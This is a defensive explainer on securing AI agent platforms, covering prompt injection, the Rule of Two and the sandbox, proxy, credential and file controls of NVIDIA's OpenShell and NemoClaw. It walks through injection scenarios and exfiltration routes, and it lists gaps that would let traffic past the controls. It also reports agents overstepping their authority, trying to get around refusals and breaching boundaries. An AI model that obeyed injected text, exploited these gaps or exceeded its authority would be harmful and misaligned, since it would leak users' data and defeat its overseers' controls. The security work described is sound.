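# Enterprise security layers for AI agent platforms: network policies, file allowlists and scanning for injected instructions

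## How injected instructions reach an agent, and where controls can be placed

AI agents are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, running code and reading the results, with little step-by-step supervision. A company that uses an agent to sort mail or process invoices must give it access to mailboxes, files and payment systems. Many companies now limit that access with separate security software, which restricts the servers the agent can contact and the files it can open, checks its requests against written rules, and scans incoming text for instructions planted by outsiders. Much of this software exists because language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from a stranger's.

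### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The agent platform is the software that runs the model, connects it to tools, files and accounts, and turns its text into action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, calls this layer a "harness" and warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself.

The platform and the model work in a loop. The platform sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or send an email. The platform executes any tool call and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text again to choose its next step. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of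 times.

In a hypothetical case, an employee in a purchasing department asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. The agent has tools to read the mailbox, open files on the company's shared drive and send email. It retrieves eleven messages. Ten are about prices and delivery dates, but the eleventh, from an address nobody in the company knows, includes a paragraph telling the agent to send the current price agreement to an outside address along with the summary. The model receives this paragraph in the same text as the employee's request and may act on it.

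### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model takes as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form that expects a name or a number. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which every entry was direct. An injection is indirect when it arrives in a web page, an email, a file or a tool result.

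Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker needs no access to an application and can instead leave text where the application is likely to retrieve it. Until then, most people had assumed that an attacker would type prompts into the model directly. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools.

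*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides a model's input into a trusted prompt, which the developer writes, and untrusted data, which covers retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, so it can follow instructions in the data as if they were part of the prompt.

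*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is quite possible nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. The practical advice is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and to ask whether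 the company could accept the consequences.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The stranger's email does damage only because the agent can open the price agreement, reads mail from strangers, and can send messages out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can fetch private data and send it to whoever wrote the untrusted content.

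Outward communication includes web requests as well as email. An image's web address can carry stolen data out when a tool loads the image, and a link can do the same when the user clicks it. By mid-2025 Willison had collected dozens of reports of such leaks, in products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outward route. This fix is harder to apply when users combine tools from several vendors, because no single vendor sees the whole combination.

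Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- [A] the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers agents that can delete records or make payments but cannot send data to the attacker. The rule therefore covers sabotage as well as theft.

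Meta's example of an email assistant closely resembles the purchasing department's, so the same options apply. The company could drop A and let the agent read only mail from known suppliers. It could drop B and cut the agent off from the shared drive and other private data. Or it could restrict C, so that the agent sends mail only to approved recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each choice limits what the agent can do, and none prevents every attack. An attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox passes the sender filter. An agent that cannot send anything out may still write a false summary, which Meta considers less serious and leaves outside the rule.

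An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by browsing the web without access to internal systems, then gains that access through a one-way switch that cuts off outside communication. David C reports a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this principle, the purchasing agent would lose access to the price agreement once it opened the eleventh email, because it would then have only a stranger's rights.

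People want agents for work that needs all three properties. A sponsored SC Media article from the security company Sophos notes that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Meta also concedes that some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as background processes that run with nobody present to approve anything.

### Four places for a control

A company that leaves its agent with all three properties can still interrupt the attack at four points between the stranger's email and the outside address.

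When the mailbox tool returns the eleven messages, the platform can run them through a scanner before the model reads them. This is called injection screening, and Meta's LlamaFirewall is one program that does it. If the scanner recognises and removes the planted paragraph, the attack fails. A scanner can also remove a genuine supplier's delivery notice by mistake, leaving it out of the summary. David C is wary of scanners that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

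If the scanner misses the paragraph and the model follows it, the model can send the attachment only by requesting a tool call that names the file and the recipient. Before executing the call, the platform can consult a policy engine, a program that compares the requested action with a policy and returns allow or deny. Under deny by default, the engine refuses any action that no policy permits. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, consider applying this rule to tool calls the most critical pattern in agent security.

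The platform can also pause before a tool call and ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent that handles tasks while its user is away, shows the user the proposed action with its destination and content. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) explains that this approval step runs outside the model, as does an automated check of whether the action matches the user's intent. Text the agent reads therefore cannot be used to approve the action. The agent is not allowed to move money between bank accounts even if the user approves.

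A process on the machine has to open the price agreement before it can be attached, and a sandbox can block that step. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine enforces limits independently of the agent. The limits apply to any program that tries to open the file, which matters because an agent with a command line usually has several ways to read it. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Willison reported that the tool's file readers blocked access to a file of secret keys, and the model bypassed them with a shell command.

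The last chance to stop the attack comes when data leaves the network. A proxy or firewall can block outgoing traffic (egress) to any destination that isn't on an allowlist. This would stop the agent from uploading the price agreement to the attacker's own web server, but not from emailing it. Email goes through the company's mail server, which has to be on the allowlist if the agent is to send mail, so only a check on the recipient would catch it. Sandboxes in general have the same gap. According to SC Media's article, an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can still leak them from inside a sandbox. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, with payment thresholds in the payment system and merge restrictions in the code repository.

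### Judging text and enforcing rules

Controls also differ in how they reach a decision, which matters at least as much as where they are placed. Some judge what a text means, including injection scanners, models that review another model's actions, and the agent itself when it recognises an injection and declines to follow it. Any such judgement has some chance of being wrong.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) measured how often agents' own judgement fails to stop injected instructions. In a public competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the total, and at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus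 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because emails cost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why Willison dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks.

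Newer models resist injected instructions better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using July 2026 software versions, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place. That is a strong result, though it would not be surprising even if about 0.3% of such attempts succeed in general. Willison, who reported the test, wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any check like auto mode's could catch a malicious software package when installing it looks like a normal part of the task.

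People who approve actions are judging text too, and they often do it badly. Anthropic also reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The agent cannot skip an approval step, but how well the step protects depends on how attentive the approver is.

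Other controls apply a fixed rule whatever the model decides. For example, the agent may send data only to addresses on a list of approved recipients, and no wording in the email can change that list. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, works this way by limiting outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI states that injected text may still reach the model and distort its answers.

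Fixed rules fail when they are badly written. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its agent's output could load images, but the list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customer data through it. Anyone who found the flaw could have exploited it until Salesforce corrected the list, but after that, rephrasing the attack would not have bypassed the rule.

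A system prompt cannot enforce a rule, because the model reads it as tokens in the same sequence as any injected instructions. Suppose the purchasing department's system prompt forbids the agent to send files outside the company. If the model follows a stranger's injected instructions instead, the email tool will still send the files, because nothing in the platform checks the tool call against the prompt. The prohibition is still useful because it makes a leak less likely. To enforce it, the company has to put it into a policy engine that checks the recipient's address before the platform executes the call. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control" and apply this to reading as well, so the retrieval system should filter out records the user isn't permitted to see before they reach the model.

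Fixed rules can miss whether an action fits the agent's authorised purpose. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both satisfy the payment rules, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. An agent can overstep its authority without an attacker's involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts how agents themselves crossed security boundaries in cybersecurity exercises during 2026.

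### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent, turned these concerns into a market. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, and can read email, open files, browse the web and run commands. Krebs on Security (2026) described its adoption as rapid, and by early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, the security chief of Sophos, cited research that had found more than 30,000 installations exposed on the internet. McKerchar advised running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Ben Seri of Zafran Security said that large companies would be much slower than hobbyists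 to adopt it.

OpenClaw's *Security* documentation says that most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. This stops strangers from commanding the agent directly, but it does not protect against instructions in emails that the agent reads for its owner. For those, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page recommends a capable model as the first and easiest layer, backed by tool policies, approvals, sandboxing and allowlists for anything important. The sandbox is off by default.

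Other companies began to sell or give away what the default installation lacked. In March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, which adds NVIDIA's models and its new OpenShell runtime to OpenClaw with a single command (VentureBeat, 2026). OpenShell uses one policy file to set limits on network, files and processes. In September, Lin (2026) introduced OpenClaw's own edition for companies in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writing that most IT departments still banned such platforms by default and offering the new edition for internal pilots only.

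## NVIDIA OpenShell: one policy file for network, files and processes

OpenShell runs an agent inside a sandbox and checks its network connections against a policy file written by the company using it. The same file lists the directories the agent may open and can set the user account it runs under. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have their own protections, but these run inside the agent. When NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026, it argued that an agent with full access and only internal guardrails has to enforce its own restrictions. OpenShell instead enforces the policy through the operating system and a separate program outside the sandbox.

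### Sandbox, supervisor and gateway

One command starts OpenClaw, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in a sandbox without changes to the agent. Its plugins, tools and model-written code run there too. NVIDIA advises against leaving the agent platform outside and letting it call the sandbox as a tool to execute code, because the agent could then choose not to use the sandbox. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, get their own sandboxes, with a fixed limit on their permissions.

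Each sandbox has a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that decides whether to allow each outgoing connection. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys for the services the agent uses. A gateway manages many sandboxes at once. It creates and deletes them, distributes their policies, and keeps different teams' workspaces apart. NVIDIA also supplies a policy prover, which checks what a policy would permit.

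The supervisor can check only the connections that pass through it. Administrators often route traffic through a proxy by setting an environment variable to the proxy's address, but a program can ignore the variable. OpenShell therefore closes the other routes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a sandbox under Docker or Podman, two common container programs, has a private local channel to the supervisor and no network. A sandbox in a virtual machine has no network card. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the barrier depends on the cluster's network rules. Some Kubernetes network plugins accept such rules without enforcing them, so NVIDIA tells operators to check that their plugin does enforce them.

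### From early preview to version 0.1

NVIDIA released OpenShell as open-source software on 16 March 2026, initially describing it as an early preview. The March design included a privacy router, which kept sensitive material on models running on the user's own hardware and sent work to outside models such as Claude or GPT only when the policy allowed it. In the current documentation, an outside model is a network destination like any other, and the agent can't reach it until an operator attaches a provider and the policy allows that provider's address.

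NVIDIA released OpenShell 0.1.0 with the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes the platform as combining OpenShell with Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. By the end of the month, OpenShell had reached version 0.1.2. In October, NVIDIA published a reference architecture, a recommended setup of its hardware and software for running agents at scale. The architecture supports Linux, Kubernetes and Windows, and the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026).

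Since the spring, NVIDIA has moved the supervisor outside the agent's container or virtual machine. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the earlier design, in which a supervisor inside each sandbox launched the agent and enforced the policy. An agent that escaped its restrictions would have been in the same container as the supervisor. To tamper with the supervisor now, the agent would have to break out of its container or virtual machine, or find a flaw in the channel connecting it to the supervisor.

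### The path of one outbound request

Suppose an agent runs gh, GitHub's command-line program, to read a project's open issues. The program tries to connect to api.github.com on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The sandbox passes the request to the supervisor, which uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, to look for a policy entry that matches the host, port and program. If no entry matches all three, the supervisor's proxy refuses the connection.

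Entries may contain wildcards. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, a policy may admit every subdomain of one company's domain, but OpenShell refuses to load a policy that admits every address ending in ".com".

OpenShell identifies a program by the executable file that opened the connection, because a caller can fake the name on the command line. The first time it observes an executable that could authorise a connection, it records the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint later differs, OpenShell refuses the connection. Without this check, an agent could overwrite gh with its own program and inherit gh's permissions. The check cannot detect a file replaced before the first connection, because OpenShell treats the first version it records as genuine.

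A program also qualifies if one of its ancestors (the program that started it, the one that started that, and so on) is on the list. Developers often need this because an approved tool may start helpers that make the connection. It also makes the list much looser than it looks, as the GitHub example below shows.

After the policy engine approves a connection, the proxy looks up the hostname's IP address. An attacker who controls a domain can point it at a machine inside the company's network, so an approved name can lead to an internal database. If the policy names an exact host, OpenShell lets that host resolve to a private address, because companies want agents to reach some internal services. For a wildcard entry, it refuses private addresses unless the entry also lists the permitted range. Regardless of the policy, the proxy refuses addresses that lead back to the machine itself and the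 group of addresses that includes the metadata service, from which programs on a cloud server can obtain that server's credentials.

The request is still encrypted, so a proxy that only relayed it could identify the destination but not whether gh was reading issues or deleting a repository. Each sandbox therefore gets its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates web servers use to prove their identity. OpenShell creates this authority when the sandbox starts and adds it to the lists that common programs in the sandbox trust. The proxy can then answer in GitHub's place, decrypt and inspect the request, and forward it to GitHub over a second encrypted connection. It also compares the hostname in the decrypted request with the approved destination, because on some shared hosting networks a program could otherwise connect to a permitted site and name a different one inside the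 encrypted request.

The last check covers a web request's method, such as GET for reading, POST for submitting or DELETE for removing, and its path, which identifies the item concerned. An operator can write rules for particular methods and paths or choose one of three presets. The "read-only" preset allows GET and two other harmless methods, "read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH but not DELETE, and "full" allows everything. Rules that deny a request override rules that allow it. One of NVIDIA's examples gives an agent read-write access to GitHub, which lets it open pull requests (proposed code changes), but denies it the paths for submitting reviews of them and for changing branch protection.

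OpenShell applies these rules only if the entry has a field naming the protocol to inspect. If the operator omits that field, requests with any method and path can reach the permitted host. NVIDIA puts this omission first in its list of common mistakes.

Some services need different rules because the HTTP method does not show whether a request reads or changes data. GraphQL, a query language that GitHub also supports, commonly uses POST for both, so OpenShell checks the request body. It can do the same for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard agents use to call tools on other servers. An operator can, for example, allow a web search tool and deny one that sends email.

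### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent needs a key or token to use GitHub, a cloud service or an outside model. Many platforms store these in files or environment variables, where an injected instruction can get the agent to read them and send them out. OpenShell instead gives the agent a placeholder, which the agent's programs put into their requests as they would a real key. After the proxy approves the destination, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

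OpenShell ties each credential to particular hosts, ports and paths. If the agent sends its GitHub placeholder to another server, the proxy refuses the request, even when the network policy permits that server. AWS clients sign each request with the secret key instead of sending the key, so the proxy removes the sandbox's signature and signs the request again with the real key.

The substitution works only on traffic the proxy can read. An operator can switch off decryption for a destination, for example when the server requires the client's own certificate. OpenShell rejects that setting for any destination that uses a protected credential, unless the operator explicitly accepts the exception.

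This setup prevents an attacker from stealing the key and using it elsewhere, but the agent can still misuse the key inside the sandbox. Every approved request carries the real credential, whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. If the GitHub token can write to forty repositories and the policy allows writing, an injected instruction can make the agent change any of them, so a company still has to give the agent a token with narrow permissions.

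### Files and system calls

OpenShell controls file access through Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system, for itself and every program it starts. The policy lists the paths the agent may only read and those it may both read and change. By default, the agent can read system directories such as /usr and /etc, and can write in its working directory and /tmp. Landlock blocks every other path.

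Keeping the system directories read-only also helps enforce the network rules. An agent that could write to /usr might replace an approved program before OpenShell recorded its fingerprint. If it could write to /etc, it might change which certificates the machine trusts.

Landlock would have blocked the shell command in the Antigravity attack described earlier if the file of secret keys lay outside the listed directories, but not if it lay in the working directory. The policy can only list paths to allow, so an operator cannot allow access to a project folder but block one file in it. The simplest remedy is to keep secrets out of the folder.

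OpenShell has become stricter about machines where Landlock doesn't work. In the spring edition of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* (2026), the default setting was "best effort". On a kernel without Landlock, OpenShell logged a warning and started the agent anyway, with only ordinary Unix permissions protecting the files. Operators who wanted to keep the agent from starting in that case had to choose the "hard requirement" setting.

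NVIDIA's current security guide instead describes a mandatory baseline. OpenShell applies it before running any of the agent's code, and will not start the sandbox if the kernel cannot enforce it. The baseline requires Linux 6.2 or an equivalent because earlier versions of Landlock could stop a program from writing to a file but not from emptying it.

The baseline only hides OpenShell's startup files and its channel to the supervisor from the agent. The company's own file rules are added to it and still default to best effort, so OpenShell may start a sandbox without applying all of them, though it now raises a high-severity alert when that happens. A company that depends on its file rules should choose the hard requirement. It should also test what its version of OpenShell does, because the newer edition of the NVIDIA schema reference still describes the old behaviour, in which OpenShell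 continues without Landlock.

OpenShell restricts processes with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Programs make these calls to the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. OpenShell blocks calls that could help an agent escape or interfere with its surroundings, such as mounting file systems, reading another process's memory or attaching a debugger to it. It also limits which types of network connection a program can create. The agent runs as an ordinary user and never as root, the Unix account with full control of a machine. Operators can choose the user account but cannot change the list of blocked calls.

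A container shares its kernel with the host machine, so a flaw in that kernel could still let an agent escape. On Kubernetes, operators can add user namespaces, which leave a process with no special rights on the host even if it becomes root in the container. OpenShell disables them by default. NVIDIA has not verified that user namespaces work with its GPU plugin, and for now recommends them on clusters without GPUs.

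### What an operator can change while the agent runs

Landlock and seccomp restrictions stay with a process until it ends, so an operator has to delete and recreate the sandbox to change its file rules. The supervisor enforces the network rules from outside and can load new ones at any time.

| Part of the sandbox | What enforces it | Changes while running |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations, methods and paths | The supervisor's proxy and policy engine | Yes |
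| Credentials | The proxy, for the hosts and paths tied to each credential | Yes |
| File access | Landlock | No, needs a new sandbox |
| User account and system calls | Account settings and seccomp | No, needs a new sandbox |

The policy usually needs changing because the agent needs a destination nobody foresaw. OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator, who can approve or reject it. The agent can also propose a policy change for a person to decide on. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service Slack, so users can handle requests for more permissions there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

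An approval lasts as long as the sandbox, even through restarts. If an operator approves a new site so the agent can fetch one document, the agent can still reach that site days later, when it may read an injected instruction. Operators can also approve too readily, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands did. NVIDIA suggests using approvals for exploratory work and writing policy entries, limited to particular programs and paths, for destinations the agent needs regularly.

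### A policy for GitHub and npm

NVIDIA's schema reference ends with a short policy for a coding agent. Its two entries cover GitHub's API and the npm registry, where JavaScript developers download code packages.

| | GitHub entry | npm entry |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | api.github.com, 443 | registry.npmjs.org, 443 |
| Inspection of requests | Yes (REST) | Yes (REST) |
| Preset | Read-only | Read-only |
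| Enforcement mode | Enforce | Not set |
| Listed programs | Claude Code, Node.js, gh | npm, Node.js |

When gh sends a GET request for a list of issues, the host, the port and the program match the GitHub entry. The address is public, the proxy decrypts the request, and the read-only preset includes GET, so the request goes through.

If gh then sends a POST request to open a new issue, the request passes the same checks except the last. The preset doesn't include POST and the entry is in enforce mode, so the proxy returns a 403 error with a short description of the violation. It would also block a harmless GraphQL query sent by POST, because this entry filters requests by method.

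Next, a Python script sends the same GET request that gh was allowed to send. Python is not on the list, so the proxy allows the request only if a listed program started the script, directly or through other programs. Otherwise, it refuses the connection without checking the method, and the operator gets a request for approval. Claude Code is on the list, so any script it starts can send the request. In a sandbox where Claude Code is the agent, that covers nearly every program the agent runs, so the list hardly restricts which programs can read from GitHub. An entry that listed only gh would restrict access much more.

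Node.js causes a similar problem. OpenShell identifies the executable rather than the JavaScript program it runs, so listing Node.js also allows any script the agent has just written.

The npm entry sets no enforcement mode. The choices are "enforce", in which the proxy blocks a request that breaks the rules, and "audit", in which it logs the violation and forwards the request. The schema reference gives no default, but according to the security guide it is "audit". If npm tried to publish a package, it would send a PUT request, which the read-only preset does not include, so the proxy would log a violation and forward the request.

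The registry would reject the upload if the sandbox had no npm credentials. But a company that uses an agent to maintain packages might well provide them, and an injected instruction could then make the agent publish a tampered version to everyone who installs the package. Adding enforce mode to the entry would block the upload. Until then, "read-only" only determines which requests are logged. OpenShell denies destinations and programs by default, but not the methods and paths within a permitted destination.

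NVIDIA chose this default because untested rules tend to break the agent's work, and it lists starting in enforce mode among the common mistakes. For example, npm normally sends a POST request after an installation to check for known security flaws, and the read-only preset would block that request. NVIDIA advises running in audit mode first, studying the log, correcting the rules and then switching to enforce mode. Audit mode records what the agent does without blocking it, so a company that forgets to switch remains unprotected.

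### What permitted traffic can carry

NVIDIA warns that the agent can send files, credentials or its conversation history to any permitted destination. The model provider is the most obvious case, since an agent that uses an outside model has to send the provider whatever it reads.

Suppose the purchasing department's agent runs in OpenShell and sends mail through a web service. The policy lets the agent's program send POST requests to the mail service's path for sending a message. A request that emails the price agreement to the attacker would have the same host, method and path as one that emails the summary to the employee. The recipient's address is in the body of the request, which the rules for ordinary web requests do not examine, so the policy would allow both.

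If the agent sent mail through an MCP tool, OpenShell could check the tool's name but not its arguments. The operator could allow or forbid sending email, but not limit the recipients to colleagues. Limiting recipients requires a control that reads the tool call's arguments, or one in the mail system itself.

Read-only access can also leak data. A GET request can carry data in its path or query, although the attacker then needs some way to see what arrives at the permitted host. Leaking is easier when a policy allows connections to a wildcard destination without request inspection, because a program can then look up any matching name and encode stolen data in it. NVIDIA recommends exact hostnames for such entries.

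Operators can add a limited check on content by having OpenShell pass approved requests through up to ten additional programs. NVIDIA supplies one that finds and removes text matching certain patterns, such as access tokens. It relies on text having a recognisable form, so it can catch a token but not a price agreement that looks like any other business document.

These rules don't screen incoming content. OpenShell forwards an MCP server's responses without checking them against the policy, so an instruction planted in a tool result still reaches the model. The policy does limit where a misled agent can send data and which files its programs can open. The same limits apply to an agent that nobody has misled. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) cites NVIDIA's observation that agents can stray from their task when they encounter a bug, a missing tool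 or a blocked action. If an agent tries to get around a refusal, the same policy applies to its next attempt.

### Sentry, the optional hardware monitor

OpenShell depends on the machine it runs on, so an agent that took control of that machine could also interfere with the supervisor. Sentry, the other half of the Open Agent Safety Platform, runs on a BlueField-4, an NVIDIA network processor that works separately from the computer's main processor. In NVIDIA's design, all traffic between the agent and its model passes through this device, so Sentry can inspect the exchange and cut it off, leaving the agent unable to choose another step.

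Sentry has a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and applies rules written for Open Policy Agent, much as OpenShell does. A second component reads the sandbox's memory from outside to look for signs of tampering. Sentry also uses AI models to classify the agent's communications and detect drifting behaviour (NVIDIA, 2026), so this part can misclassify text, as injection scanners can.

NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to cross its boundary. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, claims in NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'* that the platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 if AI labs had used it for their evaluations. Sentry requires supported NVIDIA hardware, but OpenShell runs without it, and NVIDIA says developers can extend the software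 to Arm and Intel processors.

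## NVIDIA NemoClaw: adding those controls to OpenClaw

NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox and supplies a ready-made policy. Without NemoClaw, OpenClaw normally runs directly on the user's machine. On a machine with a single trusted user, it runs shell commands without asking for approval, which its developers call a deliberate choice. NemoClaw moves those commands into the sandbox, where OpenShell limits the servers they can contact and the files they can open.

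### What NemoClaw adds and what it leaves alone

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* groups the controls into five layers. Three are OpenShell's limits on the network, files and processes. The fourth determines which devices can connect to the gateway and its dashboard. The fifth covers the language model. The operator chooses a provider, and OpenShell keeps the provider's key outside the sandbox. Operators can switch models while the agent runs, but they can set the device rules only during setup.

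Inside the sandbox, OpenClaw works as before. It still controls which senders it answers, which tools the model can call, and how it presents emails to the model. Its settings are in a folder that the agent can edit, and NVIDIA calls it a common mistake to rely on them as a security boundary. A misled agent could loosen OpenClaw's own restrictions, but it couldn't change OpenShell's policy from there. The agent also runs under the same user account as OpenClaw's message-routing process, so it can interfere with that process or imitate it. NVIDIA advises operators to recreate the sandbox if they suspect this has happened.

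The network policy doesn't apply if someone starts the agent outside the route that NemoClaw manages. Operators should also check which version of OpenShell they have, because NemoClaw's documentation refers to version 0.0.116, which predates the 0.1 releases described above.

### The baseline policy

Every sandbox starts from the same baseline, which NVIDIA's *Network Policies* sets out. It permits these connections, all on port 443:

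| Host | Programs | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| integrate.api.nvidia.com | OpenClaw | POST to run models, GET to list them |
| clawhub.ai | OpenClaw, Node.js | GET and POST |
| openclaw.ai | OpenClaw, Node.js | GET and POST |
| catalog.openclaw.ai | OpenClaw, Node.js | GET |
| docs.openclaw.ai | OpenClaw | GET |
| registry.npmjs.org | OpenClaw | GET |

When a user chooses NVIDIA as the model provider, NemoClaw applies a narrower rule to the first host, so the agent can only list models and send chat requests there. NemoClaw creates similar rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers when the user selects them.

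ClawHub, a public marketplace for downloadable OpenClaw extensions called skills, needs the closest review. Anyone whose GitHub account is at least 14 days old can publish there. The baseline allows POST requests to any path on the site, so an injected instruction could make an agent with publishing credentials upload a private file where strangers can download it. A company that doesn't need ClawHub can remove its entry in the baseline with a command that first lists the features the company will lose.

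The agent can write to /sandbox, /tmp and two device paths that ordinary programs need. It can read system directories such as /usr, /lib, /etc and /var/log, but the policy grants no other file access. The agent therefore can't read the purchasing department's price agreement unless someone makes it available inside the sandbox. If they put it under /sandbox, the agent can also change it. Landlock enforces these file rules on a best-effort basis, with the weakness described in the previous section.

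The baseline in the April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* was longer. It also allowed Claude Code to reach Anthropic's model service, an Anthropic address for usage statistics, and the crash-reporting service Sentry. Claude Code could use NVIDIA's models too, and the baseline included a second address for them, inference-api.nvidia.com. NVIDIA has since removed Claude Code's access and the second address from the baseline, but users who want Claude Code in the sandbox can add its rules separately. The April baseline also let npm and Node.js download from the npm registry, which only OpenClaw can now do, to install its plugins. The only host added since April is OpenClaw's catalogue.

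Removing Anthropic's model service closed a possible leak. NVIDIA warns that direct access to a model provider could let an agent use a stolen or hardcoded key instead of the one OpenShell manages. If the key belonged to an attacker, the agent would send company data to the attacker's account.

NVIDIA's pages haven't always listed the same defaults. A question-and-answer page updated on 28 April included GitHub and Telegram, but the April reference lists neither. Operators should check the policy their own sandbox has loaded.

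### Four tiers of network access

During setup, NemoClaw asks the user to choose a tier. Each tier adds presets, which are prepared rules for particular services, to the baseline.

| Tier | What it adds to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
| Balanced (default) | The package sources npm, PyPI and Homebrew; Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets; the user's chosen web search service |
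| Open | Everything in Balanced, with broader access to files on GitHub; Slack, Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp, WeChat, Teams, Jira and Outlook; weather and public reference services |
| Personal | Almost any host on ports 80 and 443, for every program |

Even under Restricted, turning on web search adds the search service's preset unless the user deselects it.

Balanced reverses one of the changes since April. Its npm preset lets Node.js and the package managers npm and Yarn connect to the package registries without OpenShell inspecting their requests. NVIDIA calls this an intentional exception, because inspection would break Node.js 22's connections. While active, the preset also removes the GET-only limit on OpenClaw's own access to the registry. So on a default installation, the network policy wouldn't stop an agent with npm credentials from publishing a tampered package. The preset for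 PyPI, the Python package index, blocks publishing by allowing only GET and HEAD requests.

All of these package sources can supply malicious code. The sandbox limits what that code can do, but the code can read whatever the agent can read.

The purchasing department's agent needs email, which Open provides. Open also permits several messaging services that the agent doesn't need, and their presets are broad. With the Slack preset, for example, the agent can post to any channel its token covers. Starting from Restricted and adding only Outlook would be safer.

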